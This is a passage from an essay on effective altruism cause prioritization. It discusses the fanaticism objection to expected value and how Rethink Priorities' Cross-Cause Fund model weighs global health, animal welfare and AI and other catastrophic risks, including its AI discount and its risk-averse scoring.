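Expected choiceworthiness also inherits the problem of fanaticism from expected value, as Baker (2024) explained in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Fanaticism is the implication that a large enough benefit justifies an action however small its chance of success. Suppose one grant will certainly save 1,000 lives, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future people. The second ranks higher because its expected value is 10,000 lives, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

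This matters to the ranking of causes because work against extinction often has a small chance of an enormous benefit. Davis and Wildeford wrote in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty* (2023) that one aim of the organization's 2023 series on causes and uncertainty was to test whether maximizing expected value supports putting existential risk above everything else.

In replies to forum readers that year, Davis said that fanaticism would require people to spend all their time and resources on "quixotic quests", and that this should at least potentially count against any set of axioms that implies it. He rejected the excuse that such choices never come up, because he thought people don't meet them only because they have already decided not to look. Under pure expected value reasoning, even 99 percent confidence that no such opportunity exists would not justify giving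 up the search, since the opportunity's value could be so large. Davis thinks people are right to round tiny probabilities down to zero, as they do in practice, though he called such fixes "kludges and patches".

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives also have serious faults. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* defends this position, and Davis agreed that Hayden Wilkinson, who wrote a paper defending fanaticism, had identified many weaknesses in the alternatives.

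His other objection involves no tiny chance of success. Imagine a project with a 50.000001 percent chance of saving a trillion lives and a 49.999999 percent chance of costing a trillion. Its expected value is

(0.50000001 − 0.49999999) × 1,000,000,000,000 = 20,000 lives

Pure expected value therefore favors this project over one that would certainly save 10,000 people, even though the project is almost as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Davis thought charities often can't be sure whether their choices will help or harm, including in work on existential risk.

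Michael St. Jules, a forum reader, defended expected utility with a bounded utility function, which caps how much any outcome can count. If the cap is low enough, or if additional benefits lose value quickly enough, fanaticism disappears and the standard axioms still hold. With a cap equal to a million lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of any benefit is worth at most a millionth of a life.

Davis granted that putting a bound on value might deal with tiny probabilities, though he thought it produced other counterintuitive results. One example, from his newsletter, is that if the total value in the world has a ceiling, the worth of helping someone today depends on how much value already exists, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. His main answer was that a ceiling does not help with near-even gambles, in which an action is only barely more likely to help than harm. He thought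 a bound designed to block those gambles as well would bring in a concern for making a difference oneself, which belongs to the rival theories. He added that he had not fully reasoned this out.

The ceiling matters more than Davis allowed. If gains and losses each count for at most a million lives, the gamble above is worth 0.00000002 × 1,000,000 = 0.02 lives. Someone whose only alternative is to do nothing should still take it, which is Davis's point. But a donor who could save even one person for the same money should refuse, and most donors have another use for their money.

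St. Jules's solution faces a different problem when donors are unsure whether value has a ceiling. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that even a small credence in views without a ceiling will then dominate the decision. This problem has the same structure as amplified contractualism, and it gives donors a reason to avoid any method that simply adds up stakes across theories.

### Objections to the argument

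One worry is that if philosophical evidence is so weak, a scam is as good a choice as the Against Malaria Foundation. Davis answered that people can have evidence good enough to act on without having high confidence. Most comparisons within a cause still hold under his argument, because a charity that does the same job less efficiently is worse under every theory that values the job. He thinks the Against Malaria Foundation still beats United to Beat Malaria at saving lives with nets. Some comparisons between causes also hold, since no plausible theory favors art exposure for rich American students over saving lives at the same cost. Davis writes in his newsletter that "no one knows" the best overall action and tells readers to "accept mystery," but this uncertainty applies only to the best candidates from each cause.

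Other critics think common sense is enough to prioritize between causes. The essay prompted the *July ’25 EA Newsletter Poll* (2025), which asked whether people can rationally do this without engaging deeply with philosophy. One respondent said that nobody needs deep philosophy to know that children dying is bad, and that the goal of fewer deaths is enough for some prioritizing. Davis can agree with that, but common sense also holds that torturing animals is bad and that humanity should survive, and it provides no way to weigh the three against each other. In *Does Your Charity Actually Help?*, Davis added that what people call common sense often comes from philosophical ideas they have absorbed without examining.

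He is nearly as wary of intuition, which he would use only in emergencies. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said he can tell from a short description whether he will like a film because he has seen so many, but nobody has comparable practice at combining moral theories. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested moving back and forth between a model and one's intuitions until they agree. Davis thought this reasonable, and trusted intuition more on small, separate parts of a problem. He relies on intuition himself in arguing against fanaticism, mainly on the grounds that its implications are hard to believe. But he gave this argument about as much weight as his own standard allows, presenting it as one consideration among several.

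Vasco Grilo, whose question in 2023 had prompted Davis to explain why his organization still works on global health, rejects normative uncertainty. He puts 100 percent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and suffering and maximizes their expected sum. In his essay, Davis had already replied to people with strong convictions that aggregation methods give conflicting results even among consequentialist theories. That reply does not apply to Grilo, who has only one theory and nothing to aggregate. Davis can respond to him only that nobody has enough evidence to justify 100 percent credence. Davis's own view is milder. He told Grilo in 2023 that pleasure and suffering make up more than half of what makes things valuable.

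Yet Grilo is no more confident than Davis about which cause is best. He doesn't know how much the welfare of soil animals such as nematodes and mites counts, or whether their lives are good or bad. Saving human lives affects enormous numbers of these animals, so he is unsure whether saving lives is beneficial at all. Few people will share that doubt, but his example shows that resolving the ethical questions would not necessarily tell us how to rank the causes.

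Lukas Gloor raised a more fundamental objection, though he broadly sympathized with Davis's conclusion. Gloor is a moral anti-realist who thinks it obvious that there are no moral facts independent of what people value, but he doesn't think that anything goes. He suggested that ethics might be more like choosing a career than like biology. A person can think hard about careers and still be right to settle on one that others would not choose. Similarly, he argued, it can be prudent to form a firm conviction on a disputed question, such as whether creating happy people matters.

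Davis replied that the career analogy leaves too much to personal taste. He also thought the evidence could not support a claim like "obviously true", especially as most English-speaking philosophers accept or lean toward moral realism. Gloor had argued that permanently inaccessible moral facts make no sense. Davis countered that there is a fact about how life on Earth began even if nobody can ever discover it. He thought people would need aggregation either way, to find the right answer if there is one and to settle disputes if there isn't. He admitted that he and Gloor were mostly trading analogies, and said he was "not super confident" that Gloor was wrong.

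Davis's point about settling disputes works well for a foundation whose staff and donors disagree, but it is less persuasive for one person who has thought carefully and no longer feels torn. If there are no moral facts to get wrong, that person isn't like the overconfident biologist, and Davis would need another reason to call their conviction a mistake.

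## How Rethink Priorities' models weigh AI risk against other causes

Donors have to divide their money even when they are unsure which cause is best, and Davis's staff have been building models to help with this since 2023. That year's cross-cause cost-effectiveness model compared projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk on one scale and let users change the assumptions.

Existential risk is the hardest of the three to value. The basic calculation multiplies a project's effect on the chance of a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would destroy, allowing for the chance that the project does nothing or backfires. As an invented example, suppose a project has a 1.5 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 0.5 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, its expected value is

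(0.015 − 0.005) × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives

The project has a 98 percent chance of achieving nothing, but counting a trillion future people as well adds another 10 million lives to its value.

The CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a set of studies that accompanied the model, examined how donors who dislike such odds should choose. It covered three kinds of risk aversion. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that a donor's own money does nothing or does harm, and it counts heavily against the project above. Aversion to the worst outcomes for the world as a whole may favor the same project, because extinction is among those outcomes. Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to act on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

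Davis cited these studies when he said that bed nets were more robust than any work on existential risk. Rethink Priorities also found that campaigns to get hens out of cages were cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion it considered. These are tests of robustness, so a project can pass all of them even if it is never the most cost-effective option.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

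Rethink Priorities (2026) began using a successor to this model to distribute donors' money on May 20, when it launched the Cross-Cause Fund. The fund charges no fee and divides donations among eight specialized funds:

- **Global health:** GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund.
- **Animal welfare:** the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by the Navigation Fund, one for farmed animals in general and one for cage-free policies.
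- **Global catastrophic risks:** Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks.

Researchers first estimate what each fund achieves with an additional dollar. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities explained how she did this for cage-free campaigns. The Humane League, an animal charity, reported freeing two hens per dollar from 2015 to 2024. She assumed that its campaigns had helped 6 to 15 times as many hens by bringing reforms forward. She then cut the result by 70 percent, which she said was a rough guess, because new money probably achieves less than past money did. She weighted this result equally with an outside evaluator's estimate of 2 to 44 hens and arrived at about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

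The model then sorts each fund's effects into six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. It calculates their value under eight risk profiles, which range from plain expected value to heavy penalties for possible harm.

Next come the worldviews. A worldview in this model is a bundle of moral weights, time preferences, risk attitude and beliefs about AI. Under each one, a fund's score for a given effect is

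score = moral weight × the sum over all periods of (effect × time weight)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example using data from March 2026. GiveWell's fund has values of 11,706, 910, 325 and 65 for lives saved in the first four periods and nothing after that. With time weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 and a moral weight of 1, lives saved contribute about 12,892 points. Adding the points for less disability and higher incomes brings the total to about 20,024.

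The fund's allocation at launch drew on 14 worldviews, each with a credence. The model divides an assumed $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score as it receives money, since the best opportunities usually get funded first. It does this with each of nine aggregation methods and takes a weighted average of the nine budgets. Davis said he chose the aggregation methods. His essay had found that the choice of method can change a budget substantially, so averaging is a sensible precaution, but the result still depends on the weights.

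At launch, 46 percent of the money went to animal welfare, including 13 percent to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The other 54 percent went to global health and catastrophic risks, including Longview's AI fund. Rethink Priorities is less confident in how it divides money among AI, nuclear and biological risks than in the rest of the allocation, because that division depends on how much each contributes to total extinction risk.

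Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and results that are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk. Animal welfare does not receive all the money because global health can absorb more before returns fall. In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Maja Nenadov Webster reported a first distribution of more than $700,000 under the recommended split. At the launch percentages, animal welfare would have received roughly $320,000 of it.

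Anyone who disagrees with the assumptions can change them in the Donor Compass, a short quiz that runs on a version of the same model. The quiz's advanced mode lets people set each input themselves.

### How caution turns the AI fund's score negative

The March walkthrough also shows why AI does not automatically get the whole budget, despite its enormous stakes. It starts with a worldview that gives weight only to humans, includes the far future, and uses expected value. It then changes only the risk profile, to one that discounts the best outcomes. Under this profile, outcomes keep their full weight up to the 97.5th percentile of a fund's estimated results, 1 percent of it at the 99th, and none from the 99.9th up.

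| Fund | Score under expected value | Score when skeptical of the best outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Nearly all the expected value of work to prevent extinction comes from a few simulations in which it saves an immense future. The skeptical profile removes those simulations but keeps the chance that the work makes things worse, and that harm is also multiplied by the size of the future. GiveWell's results vary much less, so its score barely changes.

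The negative scores come from a rule that deliberately trims the best outcomes but not the worst, so they don't mean that Davis's staff expect AI safety work to do harm. The rule is a coherent form of caution, but its 97.5 percent cutoff is a judgment call, as the organization acknowledges, and a different cutoff would change the results.

How the model combines the two views matters as much. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives the skeptical view 80 percent credence and the expected-value view 20 percent. Splitting the budget by credence sends $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than GiveWell's score. The AI fund has the lowest weighted score of the five under that method, at 0.2 × 1.10 × 10³⁰ − 0.8 × 2.71 × 10³¹, or about −2.1 × 10³¹.

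The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's seven scenarios, not even the one that gives $100 million to the expected-value worldview. In that scenario, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million. These are teaching examples, not the real allocation, but they suggest that AI has two separate problems in this model: it looks bad to cautious people, and it scores only a tenth as well as biosecurity even for people who aren't cautious at all.

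### The AI discount

The AI discount is a percentage cut to the estimated value of work not aimed at AI risk, because AI may undo or overtake that work. At launch, Rethink Priorities tied the discount to the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe, so under a worldview with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the score of every fund not aimed at AI risk would fall by 20 percent. Davis described the discount more broadly, as also covering futures in which everyone survives but AI makes today's charities less useful. The discount applies to biosecurity and nuclear work too.

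The inputs at launch used a 40 percent discount. Davis said he had informally asked several people in cause prioritization and AI, including some at AI labs, what discount seemed appropriate, and based the figure on their answers and his own judgment. He called it an approximation, "not based on a rigorous underlying model," and said the exact value doesn't change the result dramatically. Raising the discount to 90 percent moves little extra money to AI and reduces the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

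Making nearly everything else 90 percent less valuable would barely help AI. Davis explained that this doesn't change the attitude to risk a donor needs to back a long shot. In a toy example of this, with invented scores, two worldviews each get a fixed share of a budget that can go only to health or AI.

| | Cautious worldview (80 percent of the budget) | Expected-value worldview (20 percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
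| AI score | −5 | 1,000 |
| Health score, no discount | 100 | 100 |
| Health score, 40 percent discount | 60 | 60 |
| Health score, 90 percent discount | 10 | 10 |
| Where the money goes | Health every time | AI every time |

AI gets 20 percent of the budget however much the value of health spending is discounted. Under the cautious worldview, AI spending has negative value, so health spending still ranks higher after any discount below 100 percent. Under the other worldview, AI spending already ranked higher before the discount.

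A bigger discount on a rival's score matters only where AI has a positive score but is behind. With a 40 percent discount, AI overtakes a rival if it originally scored more than 60 percent as much. With a 90 percent discount, the threshold is 10 percent. In the March data, the AI fund scored 9.8 percent as much as Sentinel Bio under expected value, so a 90 percent discount would have left Sentinel Bio slightly ahead for the first grant, but the AI fund would have overtaken it once diminishing returns set in.

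Davis's claim is believable as a description of the model but is weaker evidence about what donors should do if they come to expect dramatic changes from AI. Someone who raises the discount to 90 percent because AI looks more dangerous should probably also revise the estimate of what AI safety work achieves, since changing the discount doesn't change that estimate. The organization says that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift significant portions of the allocation, so this input deserves more attention than the discount.

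Davis wants a better basis for the discount, perhaps a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. He cares more about distinguishing work becoming less effective from work becoming less likely to have any effect, which the single figure combines, and about when each would happen in each cause area. Timing matters for GiveWell, for example, because about 90 percent of its lives-saved total, before time weights, falls in the first five years. If AI made everything after that worthless, the total would drop by about a tenth, but the blanket discount cuts it by 40 percent.

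He could also imagine separate discounts for nuclear and biological risks. Some AI catastrophes might happen by biological means, so a stockpile of protective equipment could be worth more in a world with dangerous AI.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that partly does this. It models extinction separately and gives each fund its own multiplier, which raises or lowers the fund's estimated value to account for AI's other effects, such as speeding up the research the fund pays for. This version also uses six aggregation methods instead of nine. It separates the probability that an animal matters morally from how much it matters if it does, which lets a cautious donor treat helping a chicken as a gamble.

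### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

Some people in effective altruism go much further than a 40 percent discount and think transformative AI is so close that work in other areas is useless or nearly so. One argument is that if AI goes well, it will cure malaria and end factory farming more cheaply than charities can. Another is that if it goes badly, everyone will be dead and today's work won't matter. A third is that if nobody can tell what AI will do, donors should save their resources and make new plans afterward.

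Researchers on the Worldview Investigations Team have answered each of these in a post that Davis gave feedback on. They doubt that most problems persist for lack of intelligence. Effective HIV drugs exist, but political decisions in the United States have taken away much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. Cheap cultured meat would still face reluctant customers and a meat industry with its own AI. An AI that faithfully served people's current preferences might make factory farming more efficient instead of ending it.

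They answer the pessimistic version by pointing out that a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe leaves a 90 percent chance that work on health and animals will still have mattered. They also argue against waiting, because a field that stops work loses its experts, and uncertainty about AI makes today's AI projects harder to judge too. They add that work in other fields can help the AI transition, for example when biosecurity projects build habits of international cooperation.

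These replies are effective against the claim that everything else is useless, but less so against the claim that AI is more important. Several readers thought the second claim was the real argument, and the researchers had deliberately set it aside. Malaria nets could keep all their value and still be a worse use of money than AI safety. Answering the second claim requires comparing the two, which the organization attempts to do with the Cross-Cause Fund's model.

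One reader proposed a middle position, that AI removes perhaps 50 to 90 percent of the value of other work. The researchers agreed that AI could substantially reduce many estimates but rejected any general percentage, because it could also make some projects more valuable. For example, if AI gives more people the knowledge to make biological weapons, restricting the ingredients becomes more important. Davis later chose a blanket 40 percent, the kind of figure they had warned against. The newer multipliers are closer to their advice.

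The organization's advice on waiting to give has become more mixed. It now says that large investment returns and new opportunities might justify risk-neutral donors saving a decent share of their money, but it advises donors whose main concern is AI safety to give more now.

### Disputes over the fund's assumptions

A reader named Chris doubted that 46 percent should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might transform the world. Davis thought the 40 percent discount was large enough to account for that possibility. He added that an animal fund can change its methods after receiving a grant, and that AI might make it vastly cheaper to monitor how farms treat animals. Chris suspected that organizations are too resistant to change for this to help much. Neither had much evidence about how quickly charities adapt, though a fund can redirect grants more easily than a campaign group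 can retrain its staff.

Nick Laing, another reader, was more concerned about who had built the model. He had asked the chatbot Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare while nobody had a special interest in global health. He also pointed out that Davis had been a manager of the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Laing argued that a team's background can tilt the results of a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, even if everyone does excellent work.

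Davis replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had started out in global health research, and the global health staff had reviewed the assumptions. He said he also hears the opposite complaints from people who work on catastrophic risks, who find the organization too friendly to animals, and from animal advocates, who find it too friendly to everyone else. Since the organization had published its inputs, he asked critics to identify specific ones that were wrong.

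Laing answered that he had taken the names from a team page linked from the fund's site. He added that the organization tends to respond to criticism by politely refuting it. Davis apologized for coming across that way and offered his comments on the AI discount as a counterexample.

Publishing the inputs makes bias easier to find, and counting researchers by cause is a crude test. But Laing's worry is reasonable where an input is mostly judgment, such as the AI discount. Readers can see that number but not whom Davis asked or what they said. The organization also discloses that it has received grants or paid research work from the groups behind seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It says it estimates each fund's cost-effectiveness independently.

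When a reader named Clara asked whether the results depend heavily on giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away, Duffy confirmed that they can. In the March data those effects are on the order of 10³² years of human life, so even a time weight of 10⁻²⁰ would leave Sentinel Bio far ahead of GiveWell under expected value. The fund limits this dependence by including five worldviews, out of 14, that give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Together, those five hold 30 percent of the credence.

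The size of those numbers comes partly from the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk of extinction will fall to a much lower level if people survive it. An invented example shows its effect. If the risk stays at 10 percent per century forever, humanity can expect about nine more centuries after surviving this one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 centuries, or nine years. If the risk instead falls to 0.001 percent per century after this one, humanity can expect about 100,000 more centuries, and the same cut adds 1,000 centuries.

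Duffy said the model largely adopts the hypothesis because it makes the calculation manageable and is common among people who work on these risks. She acknowledged that it may be false and wanted future versions to include other paths, such as constant risk or repeated dangerous periods. She also suggested discounting estimates more heavily the further they reach into the future, which her colleague David Bernard had discussed in the CURVE sequence. The newer version can give distant effects less weight under each worldview, either because they may fade or because nobody can tell whether they are good or bad.

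Vasco Grilo thought it inconsistent to include such distant effects but leave out soil ants and termites, which cage-free campaigns may affect by changing how much land is used to grow feed. Duffy replied that researchers have frameworks for valuing the prevention of extinction and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. That is a fair reason to start with extinction. But researchers can agree that extinction would be bad without knowing whether a particular AI project makes it less likely, and the AI fund's negative score comes from the chance of backfiring.

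Duffy told Clara in the launch discussion that a detailed sensitivity analysis was coming soon. The organization was still preparing it in mid-November 2026.
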